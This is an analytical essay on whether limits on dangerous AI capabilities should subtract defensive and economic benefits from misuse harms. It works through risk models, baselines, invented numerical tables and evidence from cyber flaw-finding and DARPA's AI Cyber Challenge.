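# Should limits on dangerous AI capabilities count benefits as well as harms?

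## Capability limits and the question of benefits

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator demands further safeguards or a halt. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to setting thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The thresholds developers have published since mostly concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. One way to choose a threshold is to decide how much harm society will accept, estimate how much harm a given ability adds, and set the limit where the added harm reaches the accepted level. This method leaves open how to treat the benefits of the same ability.

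An AI model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder break into a hospital's network, or help the maintainer of the network's code fix the same flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system, an AI pipeline called TitanCA, whose developers report 203 confirmed "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software) in open-source projects. The paper treats this figure as evidence that AI has already passed one level on a scale of offensive ability, but maintainers can also now repair those flaws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says in a footnote that automated flaw-finding could end up helping defence more than offence, provided that defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them.

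An AI that can find software flaws can help attackers break into systems and help defenders patch them. A regulator who counts only the break-ins will set a low limit on this ability, but counting the patches too may lead them to set a higher limit or none at all.

### From tolerable harm to a capability limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the backward derivation in three steps. It begins with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Whoever writes the threshold must also specify which harms count, over what period, in what territory, and how directly the model must have caused them. Koessler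 and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months because it fits the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would fall outside that period.

Next comes a risk model, which maps the pathways from an ability to a harm. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a simple product for each kind of attack:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

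They work this out with AI and without it, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. The chance of success is often the product of several probabilities, because an intruder has to get into the network, move through it and reach something valuable, and failure at any stage ends the attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

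The last step is to find the level of ability at which the modelled harm reaches the risk threshold. That level, stated so that testers can check for it, becomes the capability threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer must apply the safeguards that would bring the harm back below the risk threshold.

Nobody can yet estimate the risk from a particular model with much confidence, but testers can at least observe what it does. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this as the reason developers prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues agree, and want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Translating risk thresholds into capability thresholds is hard, as several experts said at a meeting summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier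 AI*.

In practice, capability limits are often not fully connected to an assessment of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. That framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to the definition. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely it was to do so, which can produce limits tighter than the risk warrants.

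Even Anterola and colleagues, who do build the harm model, don't base their lowest cyber threshold on it. They set that threshold at the point where a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at all, and they say it would stand even if the harm figures changed. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete the attack, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For biology, Anterola and colleagues judge the evidence too thin to support any number. For now, subtracting benefits from harms would therefore mean subtracting one rough estimate from another.

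### Gross, marginal and net harm

Gross harm is the expected misuse harm that a capability adds, before anyone subtracts a benefit. Net harm is what remains after subtracting the benefits that the rule-maker allows to count:

gross harm = misuse harm with the model − misuse harm under the baseline

net harm = gross harm − benefits that count

The benefits come in two kinds. A defensive benefit is harm averted because defenders use the same capability to counter AI-assisted attacks or other threats. An economic benefit is a gain in output, income or consumer welfare. The flaw-finding model provides a defensive benefit when it lets a hospital fix a security flaw before an intruder finds it, and an economic benefit when it saves a games studio a month of debugging.

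The general management standard ISO 31000 defines "risk" broadly enough to include opportunities, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 limits it to harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Writers on AI thresholds generally follow the safety usage.

The distinction between gross and net is also less clear than the two equations suggest. Anterola and colleagues have no separate term for benefits in their harm formulas, but defenders' patches could still lower the estimate by reducing the chance that an attack succeeds. In their central calculation, AI can only increase harm, by adding attempts and, for the less sophisticated attackers, by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Another modeller could assume that defenders use the AI too, and report the lower figure as misuse harm without mentioning a benefit. Readers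 of such an estimate need to know who the modeller assumed would have access to the AI.

Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a stated baseline. It differs from net harm, though the two are easy to confuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the "net added risk" of a downloadable model minimal if the model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. That judgement compares the model with other sources of harm and does not take benefits into account.

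Marginal risk can be measured against two baselines, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. One is a world without the technology. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every parameter of a scenario as if language models did not exist, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, then estimates how much the models add. The other baseline includes the AI that rivals have already released. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies allow them to lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

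The flaw-finding model may add a great many break-ins compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with a world where equivalent models are already on sale. If five companies each release such a model, each can truthfully report that its own adds next to nothing to the harm from the other four, yet the total harm is as large as ever. Ziosi and colleagues relate the worry that shifting baselines produce a "boiling frog", with absolute risk climbing while no single release looks responsible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls the comparison with existing models a slippery slope, particularly for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can recall those after release. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and attacks the concept of marginal risk itself as a licence for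 unacceptable risk-taking.

That last objection goes too far. Cyberattacks happened before language models, so a limit on AI has to concern what AI adds to them. For hazards of this sort, Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal to total risk, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Comparing a model with its rivals can also be reasonable, since withholding it prevents little harm if intruders can already get the same help elsewhere. But this reasoning is dangerous if every developer follows it at once, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

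Benefits have to be measured against the same baseline as harms. If a company says that its model adds no break-ins because intruders already have an equivalent, it cannot also take credit for every flaw that defenders patch with the model, because defenders already have the equivalent too.

### Three moments at which benefits can enter

Benefits can affect a limit when someone sets the threshold, when someone applies it to a particular model, and when a developer chooses safeguards. People who disagree about "counting benefits" sometimes have different decisions in mind.

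Koessler and colleagues argue in a footnote that whoever defines a risk threshold should always take benefits into account. They reason that the greater an activity's benefits, the more risk it may be reasonable to accept, and so the looser the threshold should be. They note that guidance on risk often bars any appeal to benefits once a risk has passed the unacceptable level, but they read this as a rule about using a threshold rather than defining one.

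The footnote contains no argument, but the rest of the paper supplies material for one. In its survey of other industries, regulators set tolerable levels of risk by looking at the risks people already run in ordinary life, by copying another industry's figures, or, in a few cases, by systematic cost-benefit analysis. Any number obtained by the first two methods already reflects benefits. People accept the risk of driving because they want to get somewhere, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear plants with coal plants because both produce electricity. An AI regulator who borrowed such a number and ignored the benefits would be applying to AI a tolerance that people granted to a different activity for its own rewards.

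"Always" is probably too strong, though. A regulator could set the limit so low that the added risk is negligible, or could base it on the rights of people who never agreed to bear the risk. In either case, the size of the benefits would matter little. Koessler and colleagues themselves say that risk thresholds rely most heavily on the principle of utility, but that fairness and rights can also shape them. Their claim is most convincing when the tolerated harm is substantial, because anyone who proposes to accept a real increase in successful cyberattacks owes the victims an explanation of the benefits gained in return.

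If benefits are counted at this stage, someone still has to decide which ones. Koessler and colleagues treat this as the counterpart to deciding which harms are in scope. They doubt that company revenue, which maritime regulators have used as a measure, would capture something like a fundamental scientific advance.

Applying a threshold to a finished model is a different decision, because by then the developer has a product to sell. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and one of the main arguments Koessler and colleagues give for thresholds is that they settle which risks are acceptable beforehand. Allowing a developer to cite benefits at the last minute can undo much of that, and the developer usually knows more about the benefits than anybody who might check. Not allowing it makes the rule somewhat rigid. If a flaw-finding model turns out to be far more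 useful to defenders than anyone foresaw, the developer will have to hold it back until someone revises the threshold.

Some developers' frameworks weigh benefits at this point. Ziosi and colleagues are sceptical of using cost-benefit analysis for such decisions because it copes badly with deep uncertainty and with harms that are hard to measure. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the earlier decision about where to set the threshold, so it can't by itself show that benefits belong in one decision and not the other.

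A developer need not withhold a model just because it reaches a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) separates thresholds that flag a potentially dangerous ability from thresholds that determine whether, with safeguards in place, the developer may deploy the model or train it further. The benefit that matters in choosing those safeguards is the forgone benefit, meaning the part that a given restriction would remove or delay, which may be far less than the whole. If a developer trains the flaw-finding model to refuse every question about vulnerabilities, defenders lose nearly all of its value. If the developer offers it only to vetted security teams, and not to the public, much of the patching can continue. Anterola and colleagues make the corresponding point about harm, that the same model may be unacceptable on open release yet potentially acceptable under strong enough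 access controls.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, with the responses to each specified in advance. Under such a scheme, anyone who wants forgone benefits to influence those responses has to make the case while the tiers are being drawn up.

### The main positions

Four positions on the proper total recur, and each fits in a sentence.

- Count gross harm only, so that the limit falls where expected misuse harm reaches the tolerable level, whatever good the capability does.
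- Subtract defensive benefits only, on the reasoning that a prevented attack and a successful one belong on the same scale, while extra income does not.
- Subtract all benefits, economic ones included, and permit the capability as long as society comes out ahead.
- Set a fixed ceiling on gross harm that no benefit can lift, as regulators of some other hazards do, and weigh benefits against harm only below it.

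A regulator who counts only gross harm, or who sets a fixed ceiling, may still have considered benefits when deciding how much harm to tolerate. Benefits can also be counted twice. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to permit too much risk if the capability brings substantial benefits. If the risk threshold was already loosened because of those benefits, the company would be counting them once in the risk threshold and again in the capability threshold.

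## The arithmetic of gross and net limits

The four positions can set different limits on the same capability. How much the limits differ depends on how large the benefits are and on the assumptions used to subtract them from the harms.

### Adding up the harm

The simplest formula for gross harm takes the earlier product of attempts, success and damage, and counts only the chance of success that AI adds:

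gross harm = attempts × added chance of success × damage per success, summed over scenarios

A scenario is one kind of attacker using one method against one kind of target. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine of them, from amateurs who trick a company's staff by email to spies working for the most capable states. The sum is an expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for AI risk budgets, likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. An expected value doesn't distinguish frequent smaller harms from rare larger ones. A hundred expected deaths a year could mean roughly a hundred deaths every year, or a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a million deaths.

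The formula also omits the ways AI can help attackers besides raising their success rate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that criminals make 1,000 extortion attempts a year against hospitals, that 1% succeed, and that each success kills two people, for a total of 20 deaths. An AI that raises the success rate to 2% adds 20 more. If it also lets the criminals make 2,000 attempts, the total rises to 80, so the AI has added 60. The simple formula gives 20 with the old number of attempts and 40 with the new one, both too low. Murray and colleagues instead estimated four factors with and without AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the added risk, and no single one was key. The simple formula is good enough for explaining the argument, but a regulator who relied on it would probably underestimate the harm.

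An attack fails if any of its steps fails, so defenders who halve the chance that one step succeeds halve the expected harm. But attackers often have more than one way to complete a step. Anterola and colleagues give the example of getting into a network, which an intruder can do by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If each route works 20% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Patching every flaw closes the software route and lowers the chance to 20%, a cut of less than half. A model that finds every flaw in a hospital's software may therefore avert much less harm than one would expect from the number of patches.

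### What each subtraction assumes

The two net totals are:

harm less defence = gross harm − defensive benefit

harm less all benefits = gross harm − defensive benefit − (economic benefit in dollars ÷ dollars per expected death)

Deaths prevented by defensive uses of a model can be subtracted from deaths it causes, since both are in the same unit, but only if the model is what prevented them. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the "but-for" test from law, under which a model caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The same test should apply to benefits. If a model finds a flaw that a maintainer would have found a week later with an ordinary scanner, it should be credited with a week of protection.

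Defenders also need to have the model and use it. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, either because they bypass its safeguards or because they modify a downloadable model. They then calculate the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This is a cautious assumption about criminals, but it would be reckless to assume that every hospital patches everything at once. An estimate of defensive benefit needs its own figures for how many defenders use the AI and how quickly they act on what it finds.

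Someone must also decide which attacks defenders get credit for stopping. If they get credit only for preventing the harm that AI adds, the defensive benefit can at most cancel the gross harm. If they also get credit for stopping attacks that would have happened without AI, the benefit can exceed the gross harm, possibly by a lot.

This choice makes a large difference in the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues. They put cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, and the harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add, if the public had access to it, at $67.9 billion. That estimate sets the defensive use of AI to zero. Because this is plainly unrealistic, they test what happens if defenders cancel part of the harm that AI adds through phishing, email fraud and common malware, which make up 73% of the total:

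| Share of that harm cancelled by defenders | Remaining added harm a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | about $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is about 18 times their reference point of $1 billion. They take that amount from a California law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. They conclude that public access would exceed the reference point unless AI also helped defenders against more skilled intruders.

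That conclusion depends on the narrow way of crediting defenders. If defenders' AI also cut the ordinary $500 billion by 14%, the reduction would offset all $67.9 billion. The calculation neither shows that such a cut is likely nor rules it out. Its inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, and the researchers call a separate model of defensive benefits "necessary work".

Weighing economic benefits against deaths requires a further assumption about the money value of an expected death. The higher the value, the fewer deaths a given gain in income can offset. Modellers sometimes avoid the problem by measuring harm in a single unit. Murray and colleagues measure all cyber harm in dollars for simplicity, though they accept that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties, partly because converting it to dollars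 would add a contestable number. Neither approach works once a regulator wants to weigh extra income against deaths from a pandemic.

The scope of the economic benefits also has to match the scope of the harms. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a rule that counts harms stemming directly from a model's development, deployment or use, but leaves out harm to workers displaced by AI. A regulator who adopted that rule but still counted the productivity gains from displacing those workers would be including the benefits of displacement while leaving out its harms.

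### Four levels of capability

This example uses an invented capability with four levels and a tolerance of 100 expected deaths a year. The table gives all values in expected deaths a year, with each economic benefit converted to the number of deaths the rule-maker treats as equivalent to it.

| Capability level | Gross harm | Defensive benefit | Economic benefit | Harm less defence | Harm less both |
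|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 150 | 50 |

A regulator who counts only gross harm will permit capabilities up to level 2, where harm exactly equals the tolerance. Subtracting defensive benefits lowers level 3's net harm to 80, which is within the tolerance, but level 4's, at 150, is still too high. Subtracting economic benefits as well lowers level 4's to 50, so all four levels pass. A fixed ceiling on gross harm of, say, 300 would rule out level 4 whatever its benefits.

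The tolerance is still 100, but it now applies to the deaths that remain after subtracting every benefit, rather than to all the deaths the AI adds. At level 4, society is still worse off by the equivalent of 50 deaths a year, and worse off than it would be at level 3. Someone who permits a capability only if society comes out ahead needs a tolerance of zero, and would have to forbid the unrestricted release of all four levels, including level 1, which easily passes the gross test. Counting benefits can therefore tighten a limit as well as loosen it, depending on whether the rule-maker changes the tolerance along with the total.

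The results are also fragile. With defence counted, level 3 passes only if the defensive benefit is at least 100. The estimate is 120, but if the true figure is 95, level 3 fails. Level 4 passes only if the economic gains are worth at least 50 deaths. If the rule-maker more than doubles the money value of a life, level 4 fails, even though the AI has not changed.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. If the estimates of harm and benefit at level 4 could each be wrong by 25%, the harm lies between 300 and 500 and the benefits between about 260 and 440. The difference could be anything from a net gain of nearly 140 to a net loss of nearly 240. Some of the error may cancel, since a model that is better at finding flaws than testers realised will help both attackers and defenders. But 25% is optimistic. The $500 billion estimate of cybercrime has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion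 to $1 trillion, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Comparing the options

So far the regulator could only permit unrestricted release at each level or forbid it. Suppose instead that the developer restricts level 4, perhaps by offering it only to vetted users, and that this removes 80% of the harm and keeps 90% of the benefits.

| Option at level 4 | Harm | Benefits | Balance |
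|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 400 | 350 | net harm of 50 |
| Restricted release | 80 | 315 | net benefit of 235 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harm falls to 80, which is within the tolerance even before subtracting benefits, and the balance improves by 285. Unrestricted release passes the net test at level 4, yet it is the worst of the three options. Even withholding the model would be better by 50. Passing a net test means only that harm minus benefits is within the tolerance.

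A company that wants unrestricted release might point to the 350 deaths' worth of benefits that level 4 brings. But the restriction keeps 315 of these, so only 35 are at stake in the choice between restricting the model and not restricting it. That 35 is the forgone benefit, and the regulator should compare it with the 320 deaths that the restriction avoids. The general rule is short:

a restriction is worth having when the harm it removes exceeds the benefit it forgoes

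By this rule, the restriction would be better than unrestricted release even if it kept only a tenth of the benefits. It would have to keep at least 80 of the 350 in benefits, or about 23%, to be better than withholding the model.

Ziosi and colleagues separate these two kinds of decision. Criteria for accepting a risk determine whether a given level of risk is tolerable, while criteria for choosing between options help an organisation decide whether to deploy, delay, restrict or add safeguards. Cost-benefit analysis is one technique for choosing. Planners dealing with climate and disaster risks use another, Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many possible futures. It seems well suited to a case like level 4, where the restriction is the better option over a wide range of guesses about the benefits.

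A regulator who looks only at gross harm can also miss the better option. Another restriction might remove the same 80% of the harm by making the model refuse every question about security, but keep only 30% of the benefits. It would also leave 80 deaths and pass, but its net benefit would be 25, compared with 235. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget" under which companies may choose their own safeguards, as long as these bring the risk down to a socially acceptable level. A company may well choose the blanket refusal if it is cheaper to run, because most of the lost benefit would have gone to other people. So even a regulator who refuses to subtract benefits from harms when setting the limit has a reason to consider benefits when a developer chooses how to meet it.

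The 80% reduction favors the gross test because gross harm at level 4 is only four times the tolerance, so cutting it by 80% is enough to pass. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, removing 80% of the added cyber harm would leave about $13.6 billion a year. To get below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors to check, and do not claim that any existing controls meet it.

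### Four accounting errors

Someone who accepts that benefits should count can still get the sum wrong, first by crediting the dangerous ability with benefits that come from the model's general ability. A model that can write working attack code can usually also write ordinary software and translate or summarise documents. Suppose that 80 of the 100 in economic benefits at level 4 come from ordinary programming help, which customers would keep if the developer blocked the writing of attack code. Only the other 20 come from the dangerous ability, so the total for level 4 is 400 − 250 − 20 = 130, and level 4 fails.

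It may be hard to assign benefits to particular abilities, because developers can't always remove one skill from a model without damaging others. If the only way to prevent attack code is to train a worse programmer, the lost programming help counts against the limit. But the skills are partly separate. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that puts Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), while its lead at finding flaws on a fixed budget is less clear. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so a limit on developing exploits might hurt them much less than a limit on all security skills.

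Another error is to count defence twice, once in the attackers' success rate and again as a benefit. The gross harm of 400 at level 4 assumes that defenders don't use the AI. If a modeller has already allowed for enough AI-assisted patching to prevent 150 deaths, they will report gross harm as 250. Subtracting the full defensive benefit of 250 then gives a net harm of zero, when the right answer is still 150. Murray and colleagues avoided a similar double count when modelling attackers. They sometimes left out the step in which an attacker evades a target's defences, or treated it as certain to succeed, because they had already allowed for evasion in the chances of the other steps.

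Double counting can also arise from how harm is measured. The $500 billion estimate of the cost of cybercrime includes what organisations spend on security, so if AI makes security cheaper, the saving will reduce measured harm. An economist who also adds that saving to the productivity gains counts it twice.

Advocates of release may also treat a delayed benefit as a lost one. Over ten years, level 4 would bring benefits equivalent to preventing 3,500 deaths. Holding it back for six months while the developer sets up the restriction would forgo about 175 of those. Caputo and colleagues write of benefits that would be "lost by not deploying" a system, which is accurate for a permanent ban but too strong for a pause. Some losses from a pause are permanent, and these belong in the 175. For example, a patch that arrives next spring can't help a patient who dies this winter because ransomware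 has shut down the hospital.

Delay also postpones harms. If everybody waits six months and then releases the model unrestricted, the attacks come six months later and the yearly balance afterwards is as bad as before. While it lasts, the pause at level 4 avoids 200 deaths' worth of gross harm, only slightly more than the benefits it forgoes. Most of the pause's value comes from having the restriction ready when it ends.

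The remaining error is to measure harms and benefits from different baselines. Suppose that rivals already sell a model that can do nine-tenths of what level 4 can, for attackers and defenders alike. Compared with a world without AI, level 4 adds 400 in harm and 350 in benefits, a net harm of 50. Compared with a world that has the rival model, it adds 40 and 35, a net harm of 5. Either figure is defensible. But a company that measures harm relative to the rival model and benefits relative to a world without AI will get a net benefit of 310.

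The two baselines are easy to confuse because a single company's framework can contain both. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a comparison with a world "without generative AI", while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the same framework allows the company to justify deployment by the risk a model adds relative to competitors. Anyone subtracting benefits under such a framework has to specify which comparison they belong to.

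### Whether anyone can measure the benefits

The benefit figures in the example were invented, and real ones are much harder to obtain. Caputo and colleagues discuss this difficulty in their memo on risk tiers, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in June 2025. They want risk managers to consider benefits, because otherwise the analysis leaves out what is lost when a useful system isn't deployed. But they want managers to understand the potential harms first. A manager might assign a model to a tier according to its risk, then ask whether its benefits outweigh the need for safeguards, or even justify releasing a high-risk system.

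Caputo and colleagues doubt that anybody can weigh AI's benefits against its harms well yet. AI's effects on growth may be indirect, and the contribution of any one system is hard to isolate. AI will probably help with medical breakthroughs, but predicting how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer is harder. Some benefits are also hard to compare with harms. They see no clear way to weigh an increase in GDP against the expected deaths from a terrorist attack, or to quantify the loneliness that an AI companion might relieve. They think risk managers should concentrate on harm until they can set clear thresholds and compare the two sides.

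This is a good argument against subtracting economic benefits now, but a weaker one against subtracting defensive benefits, which at least don't need to be converted from income into lives. Caputo and colleagues themselves regard cybersecurity as a promising field for quantitative estimates, partly because organisations already report attacks. But those reports cover detected attacks, not the break-ins that patches prevented, so even in the best-documented field, evidence of harm will tend to arrive before evidence of benefit.

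Caputo and colleagues also want each tier to include a safety buffer that grows with the possible error in measurement. They don't apply this to net figures, but a net figure needs a wider buffer than a gross one because it contains the errors of both the harm estimate and the benefit estimate. At level 3, counting defence leaves 80 deaths against a tolerance of 100, so a buffer of more than 20 would forbid the level again.

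Poor measurement matters less when the decision is which safeguard to use. If the restriction at level 4 removes 320 deaths' worth of harm and keeps 90% of the benefits, it is better than unrestricted release as long as the total benefits are worth less than 3,200 deaths. The estimate was 350, so the true figure could be nine times higher without changing the choice. The regulator most needs to know how much of the defenders' work can continue under the restriction, which is a narrower question than what the AI is worth to society.

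## Counting defensive benefits in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, most of the defensive benefit comes from fixing software flaws before intruders use them. How much harm this prevents depends on what happens after an AI finds a flaw. A hospital, for example, is no safer until someone installs the fix on its machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether defensive AI tools, including those that find flaws, improve security on balance.

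### From discovery to installation

Suppose a hospital's scanners read images using a free software library that has a flaw. A researcher finds the flaw, confirms it is real and reports it privately to the library's maintainers, who write, test and publish a patch. The scanners' manufacturer then builds the patch into its own product, and the hospital tests and installs the new version. Meanwhile, an attacker who discovers the same flaw, or learns of it from the patch, has to write an exploit and get it onto the hospital's network.

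AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) looked for AI tools at each step of attack and defence, in research papers and in actual use. They found that defenders were using AI to search for flaws and detect intrusions, but seldom to sort through reports or repair code. They found no work on using AI to install patches. Installation is slow because somebody has to test each patch first, in case it breaks other software that depends on the patched code. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of 471 days for the average time hospitals take to install a patch.

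People who find flaws usually keep the details secret for a while. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows the software industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery or around 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. A hospital that takes the average time to install the patch will stay exposed for about 14 months after the details become public. Attackers don't have to wait for the details. Guo and colleagues point out that attackers can watch for new patches, work out what each one repairs, and attack the systems that don't have it yet.

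Faster patch-writing therefore does little for a slow hospital. Suppose (the 30-day figures are invented) that maintainers need 30 days to write a patch and attackers need another 30 to turn it into an exploit. If AI cuts each step to one day, the hospital can start its 471 days of testing and installation 29 days sooner, but attackers will have a working exploit for 470 of those days, up from 441. A company that installs every patch on the day it appears never faces that exploit, and AI gives it protection 29 days sooner.

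### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

In the long run, a lot depends on whether a system's flaws can be exhausted. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model of this question. An attacker and a defender both search the same software, and the attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses:

usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

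If the software has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of usable flaws is min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N, where A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. The min terms cap the number of flaws each side can find at N.

Suppose that the software has 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds 10, the defender has missed 90% of the flaws, so the attacker can expect 9 of its 10 to still work. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25 that work. But if each finds 90, that number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and then helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one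 along half of it, because invaders will go through the gap.

In this model, better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders, so the model predicts that they will favour attackers up to some point and defenders beyond it. Where that point lies for real software is unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find.

The model also assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and suggest that highly optimised tools may make such overlap more common. If both sides ran the same AI with equal effort and it always found the same flaws, the attacker would find none that the defender had missed. Guo and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that randomness in AI output will lead attackers and defenders to different flaws in the same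 code. Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so finding them protects hardly anyone. The best study of rediscovery they knew of supported him, though not conclusively. That study predates current AI, so it would be worth measuring how often two AI searches of the same code find the same flaws.

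A further assumption is that developers add no new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that tools would decisively favour defence in the long run if they let defenders find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. This condition is more plausible for a small, stable library than for a product that developers rewrite every month.

The assumption that matters most here is easier to miss. In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. This is a reasonable simplification when finding flaws is the hard part, but AI may be making the repairs the hard part. If defenders fix only 40% of what they find, the numbers change:

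| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders fix every flaw they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 75 | 18.75 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

The results no longer turn in the defenders' favour. When attackers and defenders put in equal effort, that turn happens only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix less than that, better tools keep helping attackers until there are no flaws left to discover. Even the right-hand column may overstate how well defenders do, because a hospital may not yet have installed a fix that the maintainers have published.

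*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related objection to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations that lag in security. The result assumes that defenders invest at least something in security. If a target spends nothing, an attacker who spends a little has the advantage whatever the technology.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the best test so far of whether AI can fix software flaws as well as find them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final, where their systems had to find and patch flaws with no human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), each system ran for around 143 hours with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers took real open-source projects, some of them important to healthcare, and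 planted 63 flaws. They made most of these by hand, imitating past flaws, so that the models couldn't recall the answers from their training data.

Under the scoring rules, a patch that removed the flaw and kept the software working earned up to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned at most two. Earlier submissions earned more.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That is 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them.

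In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, these results are past the turning point. The systems found well over half of the planted flaws and patched about 80% of those they found. But the conditions were favourable, because every scored project came with small test programs that feed inputs into the code, which gave the systems a starting point. The totals also pool seven systems, and a maintainer is unlikely to run all seven. The real flaws were harder to patch, at least in C, a language common in low-level infrastructure software. Six of the 18 were in C, and DARPA's slide deck from the event, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, lists no patches for those six and 11 patches for flaws in Java.

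DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares it with the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But in the slides, a task is any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on another tool's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is probably too high an estimate for one patch, because seven teams were often repairing the same flaw and the money also paid for the work on real flaws. A working patch presumably cost between $152 and $8,300. Even the upper figure is small compared with the damage a serious break-in at a hospital can do.

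One of the 18 real flaws also bears on Rescorla's argument, because the software's maintainers independently found and patched it during the same period. One case isn't enough to establish how often rediscovery happens, but it shows how a contest total can overstate the benefit by including a flaw that would have been fixed anyway.

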